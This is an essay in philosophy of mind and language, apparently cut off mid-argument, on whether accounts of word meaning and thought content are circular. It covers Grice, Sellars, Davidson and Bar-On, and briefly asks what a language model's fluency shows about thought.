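# Explaining Thought Without Presupposing Language: Circular Accounts of Meaning and the Question of Non-Human Understanding

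## Thought, meaning and the threat of a circle

Words and thoughts can be about things. The word "Paris" is about a city, and so is a tourist's belief that Paris is crowded. Philosophers call this property intentionality. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, offers "aboutness" as its nearest synonym and gives several examples: a name is about its bearer, a blue line on a map about a river, and the needle of a fuel gauge about the petrol in the tank. A name can have the property even if its bearer doesn't exist, as "Zeus" does. Intentionality is not the same as intending to do something, since beliefs, hopes and fears have it just as much as an intention to catch a train does. The modern discussion goes back to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who in 1874 took up a medieval idea and used it to distinguish minds from everything else.

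Speaks (2003) begins *Three Views of Language & the Mind* by asking what it is for a sign to have a certain meaning, and what it is for someone to be in a mental state with a certain content. Many philosophers have used an answer to one of these questions to answer the other. This becomes circular when each answer depends on the other.

Suppose a road worker writes "The bridge is closed" on a note and pins it to a post. She believes that the bridge is closed, and a cyclist who reads the note comes to believe it too. The note and the two beliefs have the same content, meaning that they represent the world in the same way and are true under the same conditions. If a repair crew reopened the bridge an hour ago and nobody took the note down, the content of all three is unchanged, but all three are false. Any account of content has to allow for such misrepresentation. The note and the beliefs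 each have a different vehicle, the physical state that carries the content: ink on paper, a state of the worker's brain and a state of the cyclist's brain.

Beliefs are among the states philosophers call propositional attitudes. People usually report them with a that-clause, as in "she believes *that the bridge is closed*". The clause gives the content and the verb gives the attitude, so the two can vary separately. For example, a cyclist may fear that the bridge is closed while an angler hopes that it is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it. Content is therefore a matter of truth conditions for some attitudes and satisfaction conditions for others.

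The note seems to get its content from the people who use it, since ink is not about anything until people write and read with it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* makes the same point about books, whose sentences are about things only because writers and readers interpret them. Content of this kind is derived. Original content is content that a state has in its own right, and the usual candidates are states of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between the two because the content of human minds is itself a product of natural selection. Even for those who accept the distinction, calling the content of the worker's belief original does not explain what makes the belief about the bridge.

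### The explanatory circle

Why do the words on the note mean that the bridge is closed? A natural answer is that English speakers use them to express that belief. Chisholm (1984), in *The Primacy of the Intentional*, gives the answer for a single word: the German "Pferd" refers to horses because people use it to express thoughts about horses. Chisholm sets this against the opposite procedure, on which people can think about horses only by using some word, perhaps in inner speech, that already refers to horses. Either direction might be the right one. The circle comes from going in both:

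1. The sentence "The bridge is closed" means what it does because speakers use it to express the belief that the bridge is closed.
2. That explanation is unfinished until someone says what makes a speaker's belief a belief that the bridge is closed, and not a belief about something else.
3. The belief has that content, on the proposed account, because the speaker is disposed to accept a sentence, aloud or inwardly, which means that the bridge is closed.
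4. But what gives a sentence that meaning was the question at step 1.

Hardly anyone asserts steps 1 and 3 together. In practice the circle is longer, and the explanation returns to its starting point through a notion that didn't seem to depend on it. Speaks's own dissertation is a good example because Speaks deliberately looks for the problem. Speaks explains many human beliefs partly by the sentences people accept. But accepting a sentence is an intentional action that presupposes sincerity and understanding, and the sentence must already have a meaning. Speaks treats all four notions as points where an account of belief might presuppose belief.

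### When a circle does harm

Not every circular account is false. Speaks offers this one:

x is to the east of y if and only if y is to the west of x.

Necessarily, one thing is to the east of another if and only if the second is to the west of the first. But this equivalence does not explain what being to the east of something consists in, because necessary equivalence is symmetrical and "consists in" is not. If facts of one kind consist in facts of another, the second kind must be more basic, so an account has to identify the more basic kind as well as state an equivalence. A circle is vicious when a philosopher claims that each side consists in the other, because then neither side can be more basic.

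Strawson (1992), in *Analysis and Metaphysics*, asks why philosophers so fear the charge of circularity, and traces the fear to the idea that analysing a concept means taking it apart. On that view, if one of the parts contains the concept being analysed, the analysis has not begun. Strawson prefers to think of concepts as a network whose connections the philosopher traces. It may be impossible to explain either knowledge or sense perception fully without mentioning the other, but this circle is harmless because tracing the connection can improve our understanding of both. Strawson doesn't excuse every circle, however. Some are so small that a philosopher goes round them without noticing, and it takes judgement to identify them.

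Speaks is less forgiving of circularity than Strawson. On this view, calling two notions "interdependent" mostly amounts to admitting that the account is circular, which would be a real loss for an account meant to say what belief is. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks. Strawson describes how people who already have a pair of concepts get clearer about them, while Speaks wants to know what it is for a fact about belief to obtain. A wide circle can serve the first purpose well. It helps much less in deciding whether a creature without words has beliefs at all, because that creature is not the familiar case of a speaker who has both beliefs and meaningful words.

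### Three kinds of priority

"Thought comes before language" can be a claim about what meaning consists in, about what people can know first, or about what develops first. Davies (1996), in *Language and Thought*, draws similar distinctions, calling priority in the order of philosophical explanation "analytical" and priority in the order of knowledge "epistemological". Instead of asking about development, Davies asks the "ontological" question of whether there could be thought without language or language without thought.

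These claims are easy to confuse, but one can be true when another is false. The cyclist knows what the worker believes only by reading her note, so her words come before her belief in the order of knowledge. It doesn't follow that her belief consists in her words, any more than a fever consists in the thermometer reading by which a nurse discovers it. Davies makes the more general point that someone could hold that thought and language can neither exist nor be known without each other, and still explain one in terms of the other.

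Facts about child development can count against the view that having a thought consists in facts about a public language, but they cannot establish it. If a child first comes to think about mortgages by hearing adults use the word, that shows what caused the thought but leaves open what makes it a thought about mortgages. If an infant has thoughts before it has any language, however, then having a thought cannot always consist in facts about a public language, though it sometimes might. Speaks defends a mixed view, on which the beliefs of creatures without language depend on what they perceive and are disposed to do, while many human beliefs depend in part on the sentences people accept and on what those sentences mean.

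An account is circular if it explains what meaning consists in by appeal to thought, and what thought consists in by appeal to meaning. It can still accept that words are often the best evidence of thoughts, or that they help to cause them, without being circular.

### Structural mirroring and the evidential circle

An account of thought can presuppose language in less obvious ways, for example through the grammar of the sentence that reports a belief. "Angus believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than it is to London" contains three place names and a comparative. Structural mirroring is the assumption, made without further evidence, that something in Angus has corresponding parts in a corresponding arrangement.

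The example comes from Stalnaker (1990), in *Mental Content and Linguistic Form*. Angus plainly has the belief. He answers "yes" when asked, and when he wants to visit one of the two cities and cares only about travelling as few miles as possible, he goes to Liverpool. But he may store the geography as a mental map that he consults when a question comes up, or in an inner code whose structure is nothing like that of English. Stalnaker thinks that in either case Angus would surely still believe what he says he believes, and it is hard to disagree. If ordinary belief reports made claims about how beliefs are stored, people would have far less authority about their own beliefs than they seem to have. None of this shows that thoughts lack sentence-like structure. Stalnaker allows that there may be good empirical reason to think some of them have it, but the form of the that-clause does not provide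 that reason.

We argue in an evidential circle when we take a system's words as proof that it has certain thoughts, and then cite those thoughts to show that it means its words. With people the danger is small, because we usually have other evidence. The worker who wrote "The bridge is closed", for example, also drove home the long way round. An electronic road sign can display the same sentence, but nobody credits the sign with a belief, because nothing besides the display suggests one. Words can be good evidence of thought, but not when the only reason for taking them to express a thought is the thought they were supposed to prove.

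It is easy to commit both faults when discussing language models. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which engineers first train to predict text and now usually train further on images, tasks and feedback. Its training material and output consist largely of human words. If a model prints "The bridge is closed", the sentence means in English what it meant on the worker's note, whatever is happening in the network. If anything in the network is about a bridge, the vehicle is presumably an activation, the pattern of numbers in the network while it processes an input. The printed sentence does not settle whether such a state exists, and much of the other behaviour one might check is also text. How much a model's fluency shows depends on the direction of explanation. If thinking consists partly in mastery of a public language, a fluent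 model already has part of what thinking requires, but if words get their meaning from thoughts, its fluency proves little until someone finds the thoughts.

### What a non-circular account must do

Any philosopher who describes the worker's belief will do so in English or some other language, using a that-clause. This puts language in the description, but it does not make the account circular, just as describing Neptune in English does not make Neptune linguistic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Galileo. English speakers report his belief as the belief that the earth moves, though he might have put it as "La terra si muove". The report is accurate, and no English sentence need have played any part in his having the belief.

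What matters is whether the account mentions the meanings of words among its conditions. Compare two proposals:

- A state is a belief that the bridge is closed only if, under normal conditions, its owner would be in that state because the bridge is closed.
- A state is a belief that the bridge is closed only if its owner is disposed to accept some sentence which means that the bridge is closed.

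Both proposals use the English word "bridge", but only the second makes the meaning of a sentence part of what it is to have the belief. The first may well be wrong, but not because it is circular.

So it must be possible to specify the conditions that give a mental state its content without mentioning the meaning of any public-language expression. Speaks arrives at much the same requirement in two stages. Someone who wants to derive word meaning from thought must first explain meaning by facts about thought, then explain those facts by others that include nothing about word meaning.

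A critic might reply that this only postpones the problem. The new facts may also depend on word meaning, and so on without end, so that no finite account could be safe from circularity. Speaks answers that in many cases there is no serious doubt. If the account ends in causal relations between brain states and objects, for example, it is not plausible that those relations hold partly because of what some English sentence means.

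The requirement is also weaker than it may sound. The account need not use the vocabulary of physics, and one odd counterexample would not refute it, because Speaks, following Saul Kripke, asks for a convincing picture of what content is, not a definition that holds in every imaginable case. An account that explained beliefs in terms of desires would meet the requirement, even though desires also have content, which would still need explaining.

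Philosophers disagree about whether the requirement can be met and whether it should be. On the thought-first view, the contents of thoughts explain public-language meaning, as in Paul Grice's analysis of meaning in terms of speakers' intentions. On Wilfrid Sellars's language-first view, public language at least partly explains the contents of thoughts. On Donald Davidson's no-priority view, thought and language can only be explained together.

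Philosophers disagree even about which view is orthodox. In 1984 Chisholm believed that most contemporary philosophers of language put language first. Speaks (2009), in *Introduction, transmission, and the foundations of meaning*, reports that over the preceding half-century the vast majority of philosophers of mind and language had sided with Chisholm and put thought first. The two may have had different groups of philosophers in mind.

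Davidson's followers can reject the requirement, but they then have to show that their circle is the kind Strawson considers harmless. Language-first philosophers face the reverse requirement. They must explain meaning without appealing to beliefs and intentions, which, Davies observes, leaves them with seriously limited resources. Thought-first philosophers have to meet the original requirement. They need one account of how words get their meaning from thoughts and another of how thoughts get their content. Grice worked on the first but, as Davies notes, did not offer the second.

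## Explaining word meaning by what speakers intend and believe

In 1956 Roderick Chisholm and Wilfrid Sellars argued by letter about whether the meaning of words depends on thoughts being about things. According to *Meaning and Intentionality*, both denied that talk of thinking and believing reduces to a description of behaviour. But Sellars held that word meaning can be analysed without mentioning thoughts. Chisholm, in a passage that Speaks quotes, proposed to "explicate the intentional characteristics of language by reference to believing" and other attitudes.

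Chisholm's proposal is that "Pferd" gets its reference from the thoughts that German speakers use it to express, but it doesn't explain what it is to express a thought about horses by making a sound. Saying that the speaker makes a sound which means *horse* would be circular, because the meaning of the sound is what needs explaining. A thought-first philosopher has to explain how someone can mean something by a sound or movement that does not yet have a meaning.

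### Grice's three intentions

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, first sets aside a sense of "mean" that has nothing to do with communication. In this sense, "Those spots meant measles" cannot be true if the patient never had measles. By contrast, three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and there are seats left. Grice calls this second kind of meaning "non-natural". Words have it too, and it allows misrepresentation.

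Grice explains non-natural meaning in two stages. What an expression means depends on what speakers mean by it, and what speakers mean depends on what they intend. For statements, the analysis of speaker's meaning is as follows. A speaker means that p by an utterance if and only if the speaker intends:

1. that the audience come to believe that p,
2. that the audience recognise this intention, and
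3. that the audience come to believe that p because of that recognition.

An "utterance" can be any observable act. Harris, in *Intention Recognition as the Mechanism of Human Communication*, mentions a U-turn on a scooter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* borrows a better example from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, in which someone asks a woman how she is feeling and she pulls a bottle of aspirin from her handbag. If her husband had asked only by raising an eyebrow across a noisy room, neither of them would have used any words.

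She had other ways to make him believe that she was ill. She might have left the bottle open on a shelf at home, hoping that he would find it, conclude that she was ill and never suspect that she had planned it. That would satisfy only the first clause, and she would not have told him anything. (In Grice's own example, a murderer leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene to mislead a detective.) Or she might have handed him a thermometer showing a high fever. He would have recognised what she wanted him to believe, as the second clause requires, but the reading would have convinced him even if he had come across it by accident. Grice holds that in such a case she shows him that she is ill without *meaning* that she is.

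Holding up the aspirin satisfies all three clauses. She carries the bottle everywhere, so seeing it alone gives him no reason to think she is ill. He concludes that she is ill only because he sees that she wants him to think so, and she is relying on him to see this.

The clauses mention intending, believing and recognising, but not the meaning of any word. The bottle had no agreed meaning for the couple, and the analysis does not require them to have a language at all. It does require her to have a thought about his thoughts about her thoughts, since she intends him to believe that she intends him to believe that she is ill. On this analysis, a language model means something by a sentence only if it has intentions of this kind.

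Some critics object that Grice gets the order of explanation backwards, since hearers usually work out a speaker's intention from the meaning of her sentence. Speaks, who rejects Grice's analysis for other reasons, replies that this concerns only the order in which hearers come to know the two.

### From speakers to sentences

A gesture that has worked once does not yet have a meaning of its own. But suppose the couple's friends copy it, until people in their circle regularly raise a bottle of aspirin to tell each other that they feel ill. Grice's idea is that an expression means whatever its users standardly mean by it. Stephen Schiffer and Brian Loar made this more exact with the help of David Lewis's theory of convention. In the simple version that Speaks discusses, a sign means that p in a group if:

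- almost all members produce the sign only when they mean that p,
- almost all of them mutually know this, and
- they keep to the practice because they mutually know it.

People mutually know something when each of them knows it, each knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Two people facing each other across a table with a lit candle on it mutually know that the candle is there. Schiffer considers the endless series harmless, since a person who knows that Berlin is in Germany arguably also knows that she knows it, and so on.

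Lewis himself explains sentence meaning directly in terms of belief, without using speaker's meaning. He thinks that a group speaks a language by following a convention of truthfulness and trust. The friends are truthful if they ordinarily raise the bottle only when they believe that they are ill, and trusting if they ordinarily believe that anyone else who raises it is ill. Each expects this to continue, which gives each a reason to conform. They also prefer that others conform, and they mutually know all of this. Lewis adds that they must know of some alternative practice that would have served if others had followed it. Tyler Burge objected that a community's words would still have meaning even if it believed that God had given it the only possible language. Speaks therefore drops this condition before assessing the rest.

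An account based on use also has to explain the meaning of sentences that nobody has ever used. Mark Platts pointed out that a language contains infinitely many of these, and that no speaker has had any intentions in uttering them. Griceans can reply that the sentences people do use fix the meanings of words, which then fix the meanings of new sentences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet shown in detail how speakers' intentions could give individual words their meanings.

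### Counterexamples, and a recipe for more

Speaks argues that no analysis of Grice's kind can succeed, because what speakers mean is not connected closely enough with the effects they intend. Someone who reminds you of a friend's name does not intend to give you a new belief, because you already believe what they tell you. Grice suggested that the speaker intends you to believe it *actively*, with the thought in mind. But speakers can also mean something that their listener already actively believes, as when a culprit caught red-handed confesses to someone who is already thinking about the crime, or a student in an oral examination gives an answer that the examiner already has in mind.

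Grice next suggested that such speakers intend the audience to believe that the speakers believe what they say. Speaks imagines a daughter who confesses to overfeeding her pet fish. She means what she says, even though she knows that her parent already knows that she did it and that she believes she did. The new condition is also too broad. Under it, someone who says "I believe that Indiana is the cultural capital of the United States", intending only to report a belief, would also mean that Indiana is the cultural capital.

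Speaks credits Neale's *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language* with another repair, which requires only that the audience *entertain* the thought. But nobody can entertain the thought that either arithmetic is incomplete or the moon is made of cheese without entertaining the thought that the moon is made of cheese, so anyone who asserted the first would apparently mean the second as well. Hearers also entertain what a familiar sentence expresses as soon as they hear it, regardless of what they think the speaker intends, so the third clause would almost never hold.

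Neale would drop the third clause. It causes trouble with arguments, since a speaker who argues for a conclusion wants the audience to believe it because of the premises, not because she wants them to. But the analysis needs the clause to exclude things the speaker doesn't mean. If I say "You're standing on my foot", I intend you to believe that I have uttered those words and to recognise that intention. Without the third clause, the analysis would count me as meaning that I have uttered a sentence, when I mean that you are standing on my foot.

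Speaks's most general objection concerns an unfaithful husband who regrets the affair. He says to his wife, "I love you, though I know you won't believe that." Suppose that he is sincere and that what he says is true:

1. Because he speaks sincerely, he means what the sentence means: that he loves her and knows that she will not believe it.
2. Anyone who means that p and q means that p. So he means that he loves her.
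3. Because what he says is true, he knows that she will not believe that he loves her.
4. Nobody can intend an effect that he knows will not occur. So he does not intend her to believe it.
5. He therefore means something that he does not intend his audience to believe.

Speaks calls this a recipe because it also seems to work against revised versions of the analysis. If a Gricean replaces believing with some other attitude, the husband can say that he loves his wife but knows that she will not take *that* attitude to what he says. The recipe is least convincing when the attitude is entertaining a thought, because the wife entertains the thought by understanding the sentence. To avoid entertaining it, she would have to have stopped listening, and a Gricean could then deny that the husband was still addressing her.

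The first step of the argument uses a sentence that already has a meaning. Without the sentence, it is much less clear that a gesture its maker knows to be hopeless means anything. Speaks notices the same pattern in the other counterexamples, where the speaker means what the sentence means without having Grice's intentions, and concludes that sentence meaning is the more basic notion. But the pattern is also consistent with a Gricean view on which intentions first gave signs their meanings, and people could later use those signs without the intentions. Schiffer similarly treats such cases as meaning in an "extended or attenuated sense". This reply is reasonable, but it requires giving up the claim that the three clauses cover everything speakers mean.

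### False analyses and circular ones

The husband's remark is evidence that Grice's analysis is false, but it does not show that the analysis is circular, because the original clauses do not mention the meanings of words. Circularity becomes a danger when Griceans try to repair the clauses to handle such counterexamples.

Grice distinguished utterances meant to give the audience a belief from utterances meant to reveal the speaker's own belief. A philosopher might apply a different set of conditions to each group, but Speaks sees no way to tell which group an utterance belongs to without relying on what the speaker means by it, which is what the analysis was supposed to explain.

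The belief-based alternative faces both problems too. On this account, which Speaks traces to a 1927 suggestion by Frank Ramsey, a sentence means that p in a community if any member who accepted the sentence would believe that p. This avoids appealing to complicated intentions. But according to Speaks, holding one belief brings related beliefs with it, and the sentence doesn't mean all of them. Whoever accepts "Lassie was a brown dog" believes that Lassie was a brown dog and also that Lassie was a dog. The account therefore wrongly makes the sentence ambiguous between the two.

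A defender of the account could say that the sentence means only what people come to believe *directly* by accepting it, but would then have to explain "directly". The belief that Lassie was a brown dog doesn't arise first and then cause the other belief, because having the one already involves having the other. If the direct belief is defined as the one that matches the meaning of the sentence, the account is circular. The defender could instead choose the strongest of the beliefs, but this doesn't always pick out the right one. For example, "I am actually a teacher" says that I am a teacher in the actual world, which is not a stronger claim than that I am a teacher.

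Another problem arises with "0=1", which nobody who understands it accepts, so we have to ask what people would believe if they did. Presumably they would accept it only if it meant something less absurd, and then their belief would not show what it means now. We could stipulate that the sentence keeps its present meaning, but that would bring that meaning into the account. Speaks called this circular in 2003 but was no longer sure by 2009. Speaks thinks Lewis's account has the same difficulties, because people who are truthful and trusting about brown dogs are also truthful and trusting about dogs.

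### Explaining communication instead of defining meaning

A research programme perhaps shouldn't depend on definitions without exceptions, since Harris observes that philosophers since Plato have succeeded in giving them "approximately zero times". Schiffer came to a similar view and marked the defined term with an asterisk, so that whether people "mean\*" things when they speak became an empirical question. Speaks replies that this makes convention harder to explain, because if a convention requires speakers to know what others mean\*, they need a technical concept that almost nobody has. Speaks also doubts that they need the ordinary concept of speaker's meaning, since a community could have a meaningful language without a word for that concept.

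Instead of defining terms, Harris would explain communication the way biologists explain photosynthesis, by identifying the parts of a system and showing how they work together. In human communication the main parts are the capacities to infer other people's mental states, to plan, and to use language. When someone says "He lives in Montana", the hearer's language system produces only a partial representation, of some male living in Montana. The hearer still has to infer who he is and whether the speaker is being literal. On this view, recognizing the speaker's intentions is central to communication, and language provides evidence of those intentions.

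People sometimes use language without an audience. Such uses count against a definition of meaning in terms of speakers' intentions, but they need not count against an explanation in those terms. A person rehearsing a speech sends the language system the same sort of instructions as a person giving one, but does so as part of a plan to pretend. A use of language that needed quite different mechanisms would threaten the explanation.

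Harris's proposal considerably weakens the counterexamples. Harris thinks that the mental system that works out sentence meanings draws on its own store of information, largely cut off from what the person believes and intends. If so, propositional attitudes cannot fully explain what sentences mean, although human psychology as a whole still might. The proposal keeps Grice's account of how people communicate but gives up part of the claim about word meaning that Chisholm defended.

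Harris also discusses a circle that could arise even if the analysis had no counterexamples. If people think partly in English, and English words get their meanings from thoughts, then thought and word meaning seem to depend on each other. Harris suggests that inner speech may begin with an unclear thought, which the language system puts into words. The thinker then interprets those words and may adopt the clearer thought that results. This avoids the circle as long as the unclear thought had some content before it was put into words. Loar took seriously the possibility that beliefs and intentions themselves depend on having internalised a language, and partly for this reason retreated to a weaker version of Grice's thesis.

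### Rich intentions before meaningful words

The question of where the intentions get their contents is most pressing for the first uses of a word. Speaks shows why first uses matter with a story set in 2695. A historian finds an old magazine article about the baseball player Pete Rose, whom nobody alive had thought about before. When the historian tells a colleague about "Pete Rose", the name refers to the player. The historian is not introducing a new name, so the name must have referred to him all along. The meaning of a word at a given time therefore does not depend only on what people think at that time.

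Speaks compares word meanings to laws, which legislators have to pass but need not keep passing. An account of meaning likewise needs one part about how people introduce words and another about how words keep their meanings. The historian can think about Rose only because a name already refers to him, so here the word comes before the thought. Thought-first philosophers can accept this case if thoughts explain how somebody introduced the name.

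Grice told a story about how signs might first have acquired non-natural meaning. Bar-On (2019) calls it the "Myth of X" in *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought*. An involuntary yelp is a natural sign of pain, but in the story a creature, X, yelps on purpose to make another creature, Y, think that X is in pain. Grice then adds layers of intention and recognition until X can use a sign with no natural connection to the message, relying on Y to recognize what X intends. A group could build up a stock of such signs, and eventually a conventional system.

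No word has a meaning at the start of this story, so word meanings cannot help give X's intentions their contents. Yet X already intends Y to recognise X's intention about what Y is to believe. Bar-On identifies the underlying assumption as Grice's Priority Thesis, which holds that states with propositional contents come before meaningful utterances, both in explanation and in order of emergence. Bar-On argues that even if the thesis is coherent, it replaces the puzzle of how language began with the equally hard puzzle of how language-like thought began.

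Grice's account is circular only if the contents of X's intentions depend on the meanings of words. But until somebody explains those contents without relying on word meanings, the account explains one kind of content by assuming another that is at least as complex.

Attempts to make Grice's analysis watertight require speakers to have even more complex thoughts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employee who is playing bridge against his boss and wants the boss to win. When he has a good hand, he gives a smile that is almost, but not quite, like a spontaneous one. He expects the boss to notice that it is fake and work out that he wants the boss to know about his hand. But he also expects the boss to think that he hoped the smile would pass as real. All three of Grice's clauses hold, yet the employee is not openly telling the boss anything. Schiffer's solution was to require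 an intention to bring about mutual knowledge, which is very demanding for a creature that has only just learned to yelp on purpose.

The evidence from children is mixed. Infants communicate flexibly soon after their first birthday, but children do not pass the usual tests of understanding false beliefs until they are about three and a half or four. Other experiments suggest that infants are sensitive to what people think much earlier. Grice replied to such worries that his analysis gives a rational explanation of communication and does not describe the psychological processes behind it. This reply is hard to reconcile with the claim that speaker's meaning consists in having certain intentions, because then speakers must really have them, consciously or not.

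Richard Moore, another Gricean, removes the third clause from what the speaker has to intend. On his account, the audience may respond partly because it recognises that someone is addressing it, but the speaker need not intend this to be its reason. Harris does not claim that the recognition of intentions came before language in evolution or in childhood. This is consistent, since an account of how people communicate today need not explain how communication began, but Harris's account therefore does not explain how the first words got their meanings.

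Bar-On looks for a less demanding starting point than Grice's in behaviour that expresses a state of mind. A dog that cowers before another dog shows how afraid it is, which dog it fears and what it is likely to do next. A meerkat that gives an alarm call fixes its gaze on the predator, which shows the others where the danger is. These animals communicate without intending anyone to recognise their intentions. Bar-On credits them with "brute thoughts", whose contents are limited to what they can communicate in these ways.

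This proposal does not use public-language meaning at the first step. It may still contain a smaller circle if the cower means what it does because of the dog's fear, and the content of the fear depends on what the cower can convey. The circle is not a problem if Bar-On is only recommending that we study the behaviour first because it is easier to observe. If the proposal is meant to explain what gives the fear its content, it would need something more, such as the way fear guides the dog's actions.

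There is also a large gap between a cower and a sentence. Bar-On calls the dog's state "prepositional" because it is fear *of* another dog and has no separable parts that the dog could recombine into new thoughts. By contrast, the woman with the aspirin intends *that* her husband believe *that* she is ill. Bar-On leaves it to future work to explain how creatures got from the first kind of state to the second.

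## Explaining thought by language, or each by the other

Thought-first philosophers need to find thoughts with propositional contents in creatures that do not yet have a language. Philosophers who put language first, or who think neither comes first, doubt that such creatures have any, so they reject the demand to explain thought without mentioning word meaning.

### The story of Jones

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars imagines prehistoric people who speak a "Rylean" language, named after the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. They can describe public objects and say what would happen if things were different, but they have no words for thoughts or sensations. Sellars then lets them talk about meaning, so they can say that the German word "rot" means red, or that a remark is true. He also lets them explain what they observe by things they cannot observe, as physicists explain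 the pressure of a gas by the motion of molecules.

At this point a genius called Jones notices that people act intelligently even when they are silent. Suppose a woman says "It's going to rain, so I'll bring in the hides", and brings them in. On another day she brings them in without a word. Jones proposes that something like saying those words happened inside her and caused her to act. On his theory, her spoken remarks also begin with inner episodes of this kind, which we would call thoughts. Speech is only a model for thoughts, so Jones has to say where the likeness ends. Just as molecules collide like tiny balls but have no colour, thoughts have meanings like those of remarks but make no sound. Sellars adds that they are not words heard in the imagination either. Jones teaches the theory to his neighbours, who first apply it to each other's behaviour and eventually learn to report their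 own thoughts without observing their own behaviour.

Jones introduces thoughts as the causes of speech, so in this story thoughts come first causally. But speech comes first conceptually, because people understand what it is for a thought to be about rain through what it is for a remark to be about rain. Both can be true, just as people may have formed the concept of a molecule by thinking about billiard balls, although every billiard ball is made of molecules. Sellars can therefore agree that speech expresses thoughts and still deny that thoughts explain what speech means.

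Sellars also wants to avoid a circle he suspects in behaviourism. If having a thought is just being disposed to behave intelligently, the behaviourist has to say what makes behaviour intelligent, which is hard to do without mentioning thinking.

Sellars imagines people who discuss what words mean but have no idea that anyone thinks. According to *Wilfrid Sellars’s “Rylean Myth” or “Myth of Jones” Argument*, Ausonio Marras considered this story incoherent, while Chisholm and Timm Triplett considered it too implausible to take seriously. Implausibility is the less serious objection, because Sellars is arguing against the view that we can get the concept of a thought only by having thoughts and noticing them, and for that his story has to be possible but not true.

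But the story is about the *concept* of a thought. Jones's neighbours were thinking before he had his theory, just as gases contained molecules before anyone had heard of them, so the story does not explain what made their thoughts be about rain. Sellars answers that the notions we use to say what thoughts are about are fundamentally notions for saying what utterances mean. He then has to explain the meaning of utterances without mentioning thoughts. Sellars thinks that if I tell you "Es regnet" means it is raining, I imply that Germans' utterances of it have causes and effects that parallel those of "It is raining" among English speakers. He denies that my statement is merely shorthand for this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* calls his theory of thinking "proto-functionalist". Functionalists hold that something is a particular mental state because of its role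 among perceptions, actions and other mental states.

### Meaning as use and commitment

Knowing that two sentences play the same role doesn't tell us what the role is. Michael Dummett's answer begins with what speakers can do. He held that understanding a sentence is a practical ability, which speakers show by using the sentence. It includes knowing what would justify asserting the sentence and what follows from accepting it. Someone who understands "The bridge is closed" knows that a barrier across the road is a reason to say it, and that anyone who accepts it should plan another route. Dummett opposed the picture of language as a code. As Speaks describes that picture, thoughts have their contents independently of language, and people merely encode them for others.

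Robert Brandom, whom Speaks lists among the exceptions to the thought-first majority, makes inference central. Nelson (2024), in *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, illustrates the appeal of this view with the example of a child who can always tell rabbits from other things but refuses to call a rabbit an animal. We would have good reason to doubt that she has the concept of a rabbit. Similarly, Brandom thinks that having the concept of red requires being able to infer that something red all over is not green.

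Inferences can be good or bad, so Brandom also needs norms. When the road worker asserts that the bridge is closed, she takes on a commitment. Others may draw conclusions from her assertion and can hold her responsible for it, for instance by asking for her reasons. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments much as players keep score, and a sentence gets its meaning from its place in this practice. On this view, a language model that produces suitable sentences means nothing by them unless it also takes on commitments.

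Brandom's account sets a demanding standard for having a concept. Nelson imagines a mouse that can sort blue objects from objects of other colours. Nobody will ever ask the mouse to justify its sorting, and it could not do so if asked, so by Brandom's standard it does not have the concept of blue. Brandom has even compared the way animals react to their surroundings with the way iron rusts in damp air.

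### What does Malcolm's dog believe?

Davidson treats thought and language together and does not try to reduce one to the other. Ludwig explains why in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*. Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what she believes and what she means by it. An interpreter who knew either could work out the other, but one who starts from nothing has to work out both at once. This point is about how we come to know what speakers think, and it is compatible with some thinkers having no language. Davidson needs further arguments to show that only creatures with language have beliefs.

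One of them starts from a case of Norman Malcolm's. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and stands barking up at the oak. Most people would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks what exactly the dog is supposed to believe. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? If it believes that the cat went up a *tree*, does it also believe that trees grow and need water? Ludwig reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

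1. A creature can have one belief only if it has a dense network of related beliefs.
2. Only a rich pattern of behaviour can support attributing such a network to it.
3. No creature shows a rich enough pattern without speech.
4. So only creatures with language have beliefs.

The argument moves from what an observer could justify, in steps 2 and 3, to a conclusion about what the creature has. Davidson can make this move because he is an interpretationist. Roskies explains in *Davidson on Believers* that, on this view, a creature has beliefs in virtue of being interpretable as having them, and the best interpretation determines which beliefs they are. But Roskies points out that interpretationism seems to support attributing beliefs to the dog, since we can make good sense of what it does by supposing that it wants the cat and thinks the cat is in the oak. Davidson would not deny beliefs to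 a person who happened to stay silent, so he needs a separate reason for giving so much weight to speech.

Ludwig thinks that step 3 is the weak point. The dog looks into the branches, runs round the trunk and settles down to wait. This behaviour fits the belief that a cat went up the tree, or that a furry, whiskered quadruped went up the oak, much better than the belief that the cat has turned into an acorn, though perhaps no behaviour could show which of the first two beliefs the dog has. Ludwig suggests describing the dog's belief by the whole class of sentences that account for its behaviour equally well. Each sentence alone overstates the dog's sophistication, but together they show how refined its concepts are. Ludwig borrows a comparison from Davidson: we can measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit without concluding that there is no temperature to measure.

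Roskies has a different objection. Even if beliefs must have definite content and sentences have it, language is necessary for belief only if nothing else can have definite content, and Davidson doesn't show this. Davidson's argument would also leave open the possibility, defended by Jerry Fodor, that animals think in an inner code without being able to speak or understand any public language.

Hans-Johann Glock thinks that these arguments show something about how far thought requires language, but that none of them rules out simple thoughts in animals. Our reports fit such thoughts awkwardly because our words are connected to other concepts in ways that go beyond anything the animal does. This seems right about Malcolm's dog. The word "tree" in our report is connected to the concepts of roots and water, but it would be a mistake, structural mirroring, to assume that some part of the dog's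 state must have the same connections.

### Believing and knowing that one believes

Davidson relied more heavily on another argument, which Roskies calls the Master Argument:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.
4. So a creature that has any propositional attitudes has language.

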